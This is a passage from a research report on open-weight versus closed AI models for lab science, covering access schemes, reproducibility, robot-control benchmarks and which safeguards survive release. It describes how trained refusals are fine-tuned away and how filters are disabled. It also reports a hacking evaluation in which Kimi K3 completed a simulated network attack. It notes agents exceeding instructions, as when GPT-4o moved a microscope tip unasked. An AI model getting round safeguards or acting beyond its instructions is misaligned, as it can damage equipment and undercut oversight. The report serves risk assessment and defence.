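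Neither company appears to have published its approval rates or typical waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate researchers are turned away. Independent scientists and small institutions seem the most likely to be excluded, because the companies' schemes involve organisational verification and often a contract. Under its terms for the general models, OpenAI also asks customers about misconduct reporting, controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. A three-person laboratory may lack the staff that a drug company already has for this work.

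*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, draws partly on expert interviews, which suggest that model safeguards often restrict well-intentioned use. Teran also warns that advanced biological capabilities are being concentrated in managed programmes for enterprises.

Vetting is an imperfect safeguard because approved users can share their credentials, and verifying their identity does not establish their intentions. Teran mentions reports that outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic announcing it for a small group of vetted partners. Those reports concern one early release and do not show how well the current biology schemes work.

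### Contract terms and changing prices

A trusted access contract can limit how a project changes. OpenAI's terms for its general models allow only the research that the customer described in its application, and the customer must report material changes. If a team approved to study how a bacterium resists antibiotics finds an unexpected toxin, it may need to update its application before it can ask the model about the toxin.

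The same terms let OpenAI suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and change the rules by posting a new version online. Continued use counts as acceptance of the new version. GPT-Rosalind approval covers only internal work by authorised staff, so a laboratory cannot offer its agent to outside users as a service. Other groups would need their own approval to repeat the work with the same model.

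Prices can rise or fall during a grant. OpenAI began charging its published rates for GPT-Rosalind on 5 October, nearly six months after the preview opened. GPT-6 Rosalind Research has different rates from the earlier versions. Anthropic cut costs for some users when it released Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Confidential data

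Scientists often give an agent unpublished material, including draft papers, hypotheses, code and patient data. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut chose to run models on their own machine partly to keep such material under their institution's control. A laboratory that rents an open-weight model from a host gives up this control.

Closed providers address this concern through contracts. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default and can sign the agreements that US health privacy law requires. It also offers zero data retention, which means it does not store requests and answers. These protections depend on the customer's contract. Approval to use GPT-Rosalind does not by itself turn on zero data retention, and OpenAI's enterprise privacy arrangements do not automatically cover the academic plan. A scientist at a US university could therefore have weaker protection than one at a drug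 company using the same model.

Confidentiality also conflicts with the monitoring that makes trusted access acceptable to the developer. Misuse that builds up over weeks is harder to detect if the provider keeps no records. OpenAI vets Discovery tier customers less than Research tier customers and monitors them more strictly.

A contract with a competent provider may protect data better than a badly run local server. A laboratory that runs its own server has to pay for the hardware, and someone there has to install security updates, control who can log in and back up the files. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut also had to build their own harness, because no existing one suited their needs when the project began. Local use makes most sense when the data cannot legally leave the building, or when an institute already has staff who run secure servers.

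### Repeating a study on the same model

A closed model's behavior can change within weeks while its name stays the same. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on 2 July with the same prompts and grading they had used in May. The share of high-risk prompts refused rose by 28 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by 15 for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20, and stayed the same for Claude Opus 4.8. A study of AI refusals would have ranked these models differently in May than in July.

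Downloaded weights prevent this kind of change, and a laboratory can archive them with its data. To repeat a run exactly, researchers also need to save the random seed, the settings and the harness, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Even then, small differences between machines can alter an answer.

Developers of closed models offer access to dated versions. In April 2026, Marshall and colleagues could still test GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI also lets approved customers keep using GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research for existing work now that a GPT-6 version is available. Such access can outlast many research projects, but it ends when the developer retires the model.

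A dated version may fix only the weights, so the developer can still change the filter around them. In May, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from a filter in Google's service, but in July almost all of them did. If requests can fall back to another model, two runs of the same analysis could also use different models. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for life science companies, advises researchers to record the exact model identifier, the time and any fallback. This record shows later readers what happened but does not make the run repeatable.

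How much these conditions matter depends on what the model contributes to the result. In the yeast analysis, the agent produced a script that anyone can save and rerun without the model. The argument for fixed weights is much stronger when the model's judgements are the data, for example when it sorts 50,000 abstracts by whether a treatment worked. If the provider retired the model, nobody could check how it sorted them or apply the same method to next year's abstracts.

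### When governments cut off access

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5's launch. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) recounts the episode and describes it as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model.

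The department had reversed the order on Fable 5 by 1 July. Anthropic had added guardrails in the meantime, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that Mythos 5 remained open only to approved US organisations after the reversal. A laboratory that had built an agent on either model would have lost it without warning, whether the laboratory was abroad or in the United States.

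Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode taught other countries to avoid depending on American AI. They point to Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the next day and advertised borderless access, and to the city of Rio de Janeiro, which published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Training and releasing a leading model takes more than a day or two, so the ban can have affected only the timing and marketing of these releases. But it gave customers outside the United States a concrete reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup.

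That backup depends most on China, because Chinese companies make most of the widely used open-weight models. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in three developers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign use of their strongest models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected China to keep releasing basic models freely, review the most advanced ones and restrict the most sensitive to domestic use. In October, China announced draft export controls, which CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, read as a potential shift away from the country's long support for open weights.

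An essay in Lawfare warns of a different kind of dependence. It compares open-weight models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold to countries such as Ethiopia, which then needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some control over its network. The essay argues that weights are useless without the technology around them. The comparison fits a laboratory that can run Kimi K3 on American chips with freely available software less well than one where a Chinese company also supplies the data centre, the cloud service and the engineers.

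Export controls on new releases would leave laboratories with the copies they already have, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but those would soon be out of date. If Chinese releases stopped, American and European developers would have to supply replacements. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 84 days further behind than K3.1 Pro.

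## Can open-weight models operate laboratory software and robots?

Open-weight models can write good scripts for laboratory robots and call simple instrument controls correctly, though the best closed models make fewer mistakes. There is much less evidence about whether open-weight models can control real equipment live. Most of the agents that have done so ran on closed models, and the most detailed comparison that included an open-weight model used one from 2024.

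### Five levels of access

A laboratory can give an agent different levels of access, from a copy of its data to control of its motors, and people still have work to do at every level.

| Level | What the agent does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Runs code on existing results | Do the experiment, record the conditions, judge whether the findings make sense |
| Simulators and biological AI models | Runs software that predicts how molecules behave or proposes new ones | Choose the question, check the assumptions, test the predictions at the bench |
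| Instrument scripts | Writes a program for a robot to run later | Prepare samples, load the machine, start the run, check the product |
| Remote automated laboratory | Sends a job to machines at another site | Accept the job, stock and maintain the machines, handle samples, interpret the results |
| Live control | Sends a command, reads the result and chooses the next command | Set up the bench, refill supplies, deal with surprises, stop the machine if necessary |

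The yeast analysis belongs to the first level, as do most of the benchmarks that Kimi K3 and Opus 5 were both tested on. The levels rank how directly an agent's actions affect the physical world, which Zhu and Cai treat as separate from how much authority the agent has and how long it keeps working. For example, an agent could run simulations for a week without damaging anything, while a single bad command could break a microscope's tip.

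The connections between models and instruments can mostly be used with any model. Many harnesses now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a public standard for giving models access to tools. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a similar standard for hardware, which Zhu and Cai describe as independent of the model. A laboratory can therefore connect an open-weight model to a robot without the model developer's permission. The main question is how reliably the model uses the connection.

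### Simulators and biological AI models

Good tools can matter more than the choice of model at the second level. *MDCrow* gave language models more than 40 tools for molecular dynamics, which simulates how the atoms in a protein or other molecule move. The closed GPT-4o completed 72% of the tasks and the open-weight Llama 405B completed 68%. A language model with only Python and the necessary packages completed 28%. GPT-4o and Llama 405B are now old, so the four-point gap between them is out of date, but the much larger benefit of the tools probably still applies to a laboratory with a modest model.

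Biological AI models are trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, and an agent can run them like any other software. SecureBio tests this skill with ABLE, a set of nine tasks that involve programs such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused most of the tasks and did about as well as other leading models on those it attempted, so the result is weak evidence of what even a closed model can do.

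### Writing a script for a liquid-handling robot

The best direct comparison of open-weight and closed models on a robot task comes from SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). Eight models each had to write a script for the Opentrons OT-2, a fairly cheap robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between tubes and plates. The script had to perform a routine DNA assembly, which joins separate pieces of DNA into one.

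Each agent received a description of the robot and the starting materials, the manual for a commercial kit, a command line, Python and web search. It also had Opentrons' simulator, which runs a script without moving a real robot. The agent had to calculate the volumes, write the script, test it and submit it. A program then checked whether the script ran and used the right reagents, volumes and incubation. Scripts earned partial credit for each criterion they met, so a score of 0.73 does not mean that 73% of the scripts would have worked.

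Every model made ten attempts at each task. For the suite's other two tasks, which involve dual-use design, the table shows only refusal rates. The ± figures are standard errors, and the scores exclude refused attempts.

| Model | Weights | Robot task score | Refused, robot task | Refused, two design tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 1.00 | 0% | 50% and 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 1.00 | 0% | 0% and 0% |
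| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0% | 52% and 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0% | 58% and 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.73 ± 0.12 | 10% | 28% and 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0% | 1% and 1% |
| Qwen3.5 | Open | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 0.51 ± 0.14 | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Human experts | – | 0.20 ± 0.09 | – | – |

Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.4 but fell 0.27 short of the two perfect scores. That gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The 0.16 gap between Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.93, which suggests that the open-weight models still trailed a closed model released in May 2025, about a year before the benchmark.

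Kimi K2.5's attempts also varied a lot. The standard deviation of its ten scores, calculated by multiplying the standard error by √10, was about 0.35, compared with 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5 probably wrote some nearly perfect scripts and some very bad ones, while Opus 4.6 usually lost about a tenth of the marks. A laboratory could ask Kimi K2.5 for several scripts and keep the best, provided someone could identify it. The simulator helps to eliminate scripts that crash, but it can't detect those that use the wrong amount of DNA.

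Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 came out after the benchmark. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of the closed model GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but did not set a record on any. It sometimes submitted Python with faulty indentation, a trivial error that can lower even a strong model's score.

### Why the human score may be too low

All eight models beat the average expert by a wide margin, but the comparison probably understates what biologists can do. The nine people who attempted the robot task had a relevant doctorate or similar industry experience, at least a year of practical molecular biology and at least two years of Python. They had up to five hours and could not use AI. A biologist who does this assembly by hand every week may struggle to write it as a robot script, and several submissions contained coding errors even after the graders fixed simple slips such as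 bad indentation.

The experts and the agents did not do quite the same task. The experts worked from an earlier version of the instructions, with slightly different materials and equipment. That version did not mention a simulator, whereas the agents were told to test their scripts in the simulator and fix any errors. But it contained more hints about the biology and the method, which should have raised the experts' scores.

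The experts' motivation may also have affected their scores. Each earned $200 per task for a reasonable effort, whatever the score, and Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have led some to spend more time checking their work. The nine experts' scores also varied widely. Qwen3.5's average was at the experts' 90th percentile and Kimi K2.5's was at the 100th, so the best expert must have scored between 0.57 and 0.73. The results support the claim that these models write robot scripts better than many biologists who can program, but not that they match a specialist in laboratory automation.

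### From simulation to real DNA

Liu and colleagues tried the task on a physical robot, the Opentrons Flex, with one model, OpenAI's closed o4-mini-high. The simulated test had used a different robot. A person gave the model a commercial kit's instructions and webcam photographs of the robot's deck, and told it which wells held which materials and how concentrated the DNA was. The model then calculated the volumes and wrote the script.

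When a script failed to compile, the person pasted the exact error message into the conversation and asked for a new version. Most errors involved the precise names of plates or the commands for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently fixed them after seeing the message once. The person ran the final script without changing it. In all three experiments, sequencing confirmed that the DNA pieces had joined correctly.

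Three successes out of three are encouraging but leave a lot of uncertainty, because a true success rate of only 37% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The DNA insert was also the kit's own positive control, which the supplier includes because it should work. A laboratory's own DNA might be harder to assemble.

The model did better on the real robot than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues suggest that it did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the physical test it had to keep revising until the script compiled. A harness could relay error messages automatically in place of a person, which would probably help an open-weight model too. Liu and colleagues did not run an open-weight model's script on a physical robot, so Kimi K2.5's simulated score is the closest available evidence.

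### Refusals depend on the developer

Refusals hardly affected the robot task, where only GPT-5.4 refused any attempts (one in ten). On the two dual-use design tasks, four closed models refused between 28% and 100% of attempts, while Kimi K2.5 refused 1% and Qwen3.5 refused none.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which are closed, also refused nothing. As with BioTIER, refusals depended on the developer's choices as well as on whether the weights were open. The low refusal rate on the robot task helps legitimate users, because nearly every model apparently treats a script for routine DNA assembly as harmless. The same skill could also help someone with bad intentions, to a degree that depends on what that person could already do without the model.

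### Mistakes that a simulator misses

A script can run without errors and still ruin an experiment. Suppose a robot uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the control tube that should contain no DNA. The simulator accepts the script and the robot completes it, but researchers can no longer use the contaminated control to detect false positives.

Open-weight models can help catch such mistakes. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) gave five models 22 rules for common laboratory tests and asked them to check 24 scripts for the OT-2. The open-weight Nemotron-3 Ultra, from the chip maker Nvidia, tied with the best closed model. The top F1 score was 0.97, or one mistake across the 24 scripts. The models did better with the rules than without them, and better than a conventional program that searched the code for fixed patterns.

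The check also found real errors in two of the eleven scripts that the team had taken from Opentrons' tutorials and library as correct examples. Both reused a tip when they should not have. But the other 13 scripts each contained one planted violation of a listed rule, so the test did not measure how well the models find unexpected mistakes. The closed models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, were also well behind the frontier when Setty and colleagues published the results in July 2026.

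Checking the code cannot detect a missing tip or an air bubble. More expensive robots measure pressure in each pipette, but the OT-2 does not, and it keeps running when these faults occur. Setty and colleagues added a camera, a small anomaly detector and a model that can interpret images. This system detected a missing tip in all five trials and an incomplete transfer of coloured dye in three of five trials for each colour. With water, it detected none of the five incomplete transfers, because clear liquid in the tip is barely visible to a camera in front of the robot. An agent that learns about the bench only through software will therefore miss some failures, whichever model it uses.

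### Remote laboratories

An agent can run experiments without its own robot by sending jobs to a remote laboratory. ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, planned and ran four syntheses on a cloud-connected platform. These successes show that such a system is feasible, but not how often an ordinary request would work.

*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which language-model agents called the workstations of an automated chemistry laboratory as tools. The agents dispatched 607 protocols, and human experts judged only 24.9% of them executable. Agents that plan such work often ignore vessel, volume or safety limits. A remote laboratory's staff or software would have to catch these faults, and that work would grow with every extra plan from an unreliable agent.

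### A microscope under live control

Live control is harder because each result changes what the agent should do next. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on a real atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. The system, AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant), uses one agent to run the microscope and another to analyse the images. Each model tried each of the 100 tasks in the AFMBench benchmark three times.

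The open-weight Llama-3.3-70B failed 60.6% of the 300 trials, compared with 29% for GPT-4o, 51.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.6% for GPT-3.5. Llama did better than GPT-3.5 on tasks that required only one kind of work, such as looking up a command in the manual and running it. It failed every task that combined different kinds of work, such as operating the microscope and then calculating something from the image. It often passed the wrong arguments to a tool or wrote code that did not run, and it averaged ten steps per task, compared with six for GPT-4o.

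Good answers to questions about materials science did not reliably predict skill at operating a microscope. Claude had outscored the other models on earlier question-and-answer tests in the field, but it did much worse than GPT-4o on the microscope tasks. It often assigned tasks to the wrong one of AILA's two agents. Mandal and colleagues tried Claude again with MCP instead of their original framework and got similar results, so the framework was probably not the cause. One reversal between two models shows that question-and-answer scores can mislead, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

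The models sometimes did more than the user had asked, which Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking". In one case, GPT-4o was only supposed to change the cantilever, the small arm that holds the tip, but it also moved the tip, which could have damaged it. Such errors occurred in 5.7% of GPT-4o's trials, and they are one reason to limit which commands an agent may send.

All four models are old, and newer open-weight models would very likely do better. Mandal and colleagues also found that GPT-4o worked more reliably with longer and more detailed instructions. Nekrutenko saw the same effect with small models that wrote genetics scripts. A laboratory can therefore partly make up for a weaker model by describing the job in detail.

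### A newer open-weight model and an X-ray microscope

Du, Luo and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States tested a newer open-weight model on simpler instrument tasks (*Experiment automation agents*, 2026). They first used the closed GPT-5 to run a real X-ray microscope. GPT-5 focused the microscope by taking measurements at eight lens positions, spending about ten cents on tokens. In another experiment, it searched a sample for a star-shaped pattern and brought it near the centre of the image in eight steps.

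The team then ran Google's open-weight Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, on a single workstation graphics card and compared it with four closed models. In the first test, the models had to acquire four images on a square grid through a dummy tool. Gemma 4 and the closed models each made all 40 expected calls over ten trials. The test was too easy to rank them, but it shows that a small local model can follow a simple sequence of instrument commands.

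The second test required more precision. Each model read the position of a small red cross from the axes of an image 512 pixels wide. Gemma 4 was off by about 13 pixels on average, Gemini 3 Pro by less than 5, GPT-5 by roughly 10 or less, and the older GPT-4o by 32. On a scan 100 micrometres wide, Gemma 4's average error would put the microscope about 2.5 micrometres from its target, which is close enough to find a large cell but not a fine detail inside it.

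Conventional software can do much of the precise work instead. Du and colleagues shifted 30 X-ray images by up to three pixels in each direction and asked GPT-5 to measure the shifts. Its average error was 3.0 pixels, while a standard image-alignment program got all 30 right. If every shift was equally likely, always answering "no shift" would have given an average error of about 2.7 pixels, slightly better than GPT-5.

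In the Argonne system, the model can run the whole experiment, or ordinary code can take over certain steps, such as aligning images. At the most restricted setting, the code runs everything and the model only answers narrow questions, such as whether two images show the same object. This suits a small open-weight model well, because it only has to judge a few simple points correctly. Du and colleagues did not report using Gemma 4 to run the real microscope.

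### Operating an instrument is easier than understanding the data

Agents running closed models are much better at taking measurements than at interpreting them. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 37 physics experiments as virtual instruments that play back recorded data. Across 1,850 runs, they tested ten combinations of closed model and settings in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The agents met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement, such as finding the instrument and setting up a sweep, but only 28–46% of those for analysis.

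Part of the trouble came from collecting and analyzing the data in one long session. When Cai and colleagues gave the agents clean data and asked only for the analysis, the average score on those criteria rose by 26 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 46% to 79%. A laboratory could therefore start a fresh session for the analysis, or use a cheap local model to collect the data and a stronger one to interpret them.

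The virtual instruments don't drift, and an agent can't break them, so the measurement scores may overstate how well agents would do with real equipment. The study also doesn't show how an open-weight model would compare. On SciWorkBench, Kimi K3 trailed Opus 5 by ten points at analysing existing data, so it would probably find the study's analysis at least as hard as the closed agents did.

### A robot arm that reuses its own programs

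Most laboratories own instruments that people operate by hand, with knobs and displays instead of a software interface. Xu and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame, gave the closed Claude Opus 5.5 control of a robot arm at a bench with these instruments. The model used the arm to turn the knob of a hot plate while a camera monitored the display, and to pour liquid while a balance measured the weight. It also read the manual files for a potentiostat, an instrument that measures electrical properties, and wrote a program to run it.

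The model's weights stayed fixed, but the agent saved its programs and notes in a folder for later runs. After each step, it recorded its estimate of the result and then checked an instrument. When it divided water between two dishes, for example, it found that about 0.8 grams arrived after it had stopped pouring. It saved a rule to stop pouring that many grams short of the target, and on the next run it filled both dishes correctly with one pour each.

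The table shows how long the agent and robot needed, excluding fixed waits such as heating. The last column gives the time for a later run repeated without the saved folder.

| Task | First run | Last run | Without saved work | Model cost, first and last run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour a target weight | 21 min | 9 min | 23 min | $8.79 and $2.30 |
| Heat and reweigh a beaker | 25 min | 20 min | 25 min | $9.81 and $7.64 |
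| Split water between dishes | 48 min | 22 min | 79 min | $16.95 and $5.59 |
| Calibrate two measuring cells | 20 min | 15 min | Stopped after 34 min | $10.43 and $4.74 |

The agent then used 13 of its 14 saved programs to make two samples of an electrically conductive gel. The job took 3 hours and 39 minutes, not counting waits for the operator, and running the model cost $36.21. The samples had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, compared with 0.71 for a gel that the researchers made by hand from the same recipe.

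The operator still handled any requests from the agent for refills, new vessels, cable changes and bench checks, and judged whether each run had met its targets. In the calibration run without saved work, the operator stopped the agent after it cracked a mould. Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once, at one bench and with one model, so the size of the time savings is uncertain.

Two other systems suggest that these results were not due to chance. *WetRobo* (2026) presents a robot kit for coding agents in biological laboratories. According to Xu and colleagues, the system took 2 hours and 40 minutes to open an incubator door the first time and 3.5 minutes to open it again. The study did not establish whether the system's saved programs would help in a changed setting.

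*BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) measured reliability over many more runs. Its two-armed robot prepared and washed laboratory plates in tasks of 20 and 31 steps. In 50 runs of each task, it completed the shorter one 66% of the time and the longer one 58% of the time. Without error recovery, the rates were 54% and 40%. If every step were equally reliable, about 98% of steps would have succeeded with recovery and 97% without it. People reviewed the requirements in advance and demonstrated movements that the robot had not yet learned.

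BioAgent's tools include π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of its robot arms. The developer of π0.5 has published weights, so the BioAgent team could retrain it on demonstrations from its own bench. Every robot and bench is a little different, so open weights are useful here even if a closed language model does the planning.

The Notre Dame approach might also transfer to open-weight models. The saved folder contains ordinary programs and notes, so a laboratory could have Opus 5.5 work out a task once and then give the folder to an open-weight model on its own server, much as Nekrutenko gave small models a plan from Opus 4.7. The second model would still need to interpret camera images and notice when something goes wrong, which is harder than following a written plan. The pouring task would suit a first trial because Opus 5.5 finished it in under nine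 minutes with the saved programs, and a failure would do little more than spill some water.

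## Which safeguards still work after the weights are released?

Only the safeguards built into the weights are sure to come with a released model, and users can remove those with further training. Companies that host open-weight models can restore most other safeguards, but a person who runs the model privately avoids them. Some developers have responded by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, so that users can extract less of it from the model. Before a release, OpenAI has also tried to measure how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model.

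### Six safeguards and what happens to them

Suppose a biologist's agent asks a closed model how a virus enters human cells. The developer has already checked the account. A filter then screens the request, and the model may refuse to answer. If it answers, another filter checks the reply before the agent receives it. Monitoring software looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, such as a series of questions that seem harmless individually. If the developer's staff find misuse, they can suspend the account.

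The table shows what remains of each safeguard when someone else runs the model.

| Safeguard | User runs the weights | Another company hosts them |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | None | Host can verify its customers |
| Input filter | None, unless the user installs one | Host can add one |
| Trained refusals | Present until someone trains them away | Present if the host serves the original weights |
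| Output filter | None, unless the user installs one | Host can add one |
| Monitoring | None from outside | Host can log and review requests |
| Suspension | Impossible | Host can close the account, but the customer can go elsewhere |

Some developers publish a filter along with the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable but trivial to disable. Filters are still useful in shared systems. For example, if a university runs the model and its filter on a central server, students cannot switch the filter off.

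Whether a safeguard applies can depend on which host a customer chooses. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model through Moonshot's own service, which ran a filter, and through another company that hosted the official weights without one. Moonshot could try to require filters in its agreements with large hosts, but this would not affect a group that runs K3 on its own machines.

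Of the six safeguards, only trained refusals are inside the model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so a user who doesn't know how to train a model can simply download one of these. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that limits on the use of an original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

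Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. A laboratory that trains a model on its own protocols should therefore retest the refusals afterwards.

### Why release cannot be undone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could do because it controlled every copy. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A similar fault in that model would have remained in every copy already downloaded.

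Removing a model's files from Hugging Face would make the model harder to find but would not affect anyone who already had a copy. A corrected version helps only the people who install it, and people who want to misuse the model have the least reason to switch.

Withholding the weights for too long is easier to correct than releasing them too early, because the developer can still publish them later. In the meantime, though, scientists who could have used the model have to go without it.

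### What the UK and US tests of Kimi K3 found

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks across 41 tasks, with partial credit for each stage they reach. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

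The agencies also ran K3 ten times on the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. They gave K3 initial access and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so an agent at step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

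K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for K3's success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network was built with a route through it, and it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, someone could have noticed any of the nine failed attempts.

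K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This does not show that closed models would have refused, because the agencies had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The result matters to laboratories because a scientific agent with a command line inside an institute's network already has the initial access that the testers gave K3.

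The assessment covered only hacking, not biology, chemistry or laboratory equipment. The agencies ran a limited set of hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, Reflection's first open-weight model, with K3 and eleven other open-weight models. Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, while K3 refused no more than 35.9%. K3 also had the highest score, 47.9%, on a set of very difficult biology questions. Biologists with doctorates averaged below 14% on the same questions.

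Reflection then asked 20 people without a scientific education to plan, but not carry out, the laboratory reconstruction of a pandemic influenza virus. Ten used K3 and ten used Beam, for five hours. On a scoring system designed by experts, the average score was 6.6 with K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but the median was zero in both groups. One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

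A trial of 20 people is too small to support such a strong conclusion. Most of the novices made no real progress in five hours, but the trial cannot show how often someone would do as well as the one high scorer. Reflection was also testing its own product against a competitor's.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A model cannot reveal what it never learned, even if its refusals fail. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model received all the text. For others, a program first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats.

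The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A more selective version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a small language model, which returned the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with public questions that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. A model could score 46% on the original four-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the choices alone. On a harder format that did not show the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

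The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing material, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning did not weaken them either. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used in the original training, and Casper and colleagues caution that even thousands of extra steps may cost an attacker little, so nobody yet knows whether this resistance is a serious barrier.

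A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. This seriously limits filtering as a safeguard for scientific agents, which often have a search tool. But someone who can find the passage can also read it without a model, so the extra help may be small. Legitimate virologists also benefit, because they can supply their own papers to a model that lacks the background.

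Lighter filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far favours removing whole scientific fields rather than narrow topics, though developers rarely publish enough detail for a precise comparison.

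Removing a whole field from the training data also removes knowledge that scientists want. The problem is worse in fields such as hacking, where attack and defence use the same skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored K3 in hacking despite Moonshot's cuts to its training data.

More recent work tries to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. If L measures the model's prediction error, w is its weights and η is a small step size, ordinary training makes the change

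w ← w − η∇L(w),

which reduces the error. The suppression steps reverse the sign,

w ← w + η∇L(w),

and increase it. Glarou and Jaggi used medical papers as a stand-in for hazardous text. With one billion parameters, the suppressed model needed more than 20 times as much further training as a filtered one to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model did.

Another approach trains a finished model to resist harmful fine-tuning. The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) slows such fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

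Data filtering looks less durable in biological AI models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) and Wei, Siegel and Henderson's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* both report that further training can restore some of what developers left out. Wei and colleagues add that the model they studied is still too unreliable to weaponize easily.

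All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn more from the text that a filter misses. Developers have also been slow to adopt filtering. Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's training text, but put off filters for specific harms until future models.

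### Testing the worst case before release

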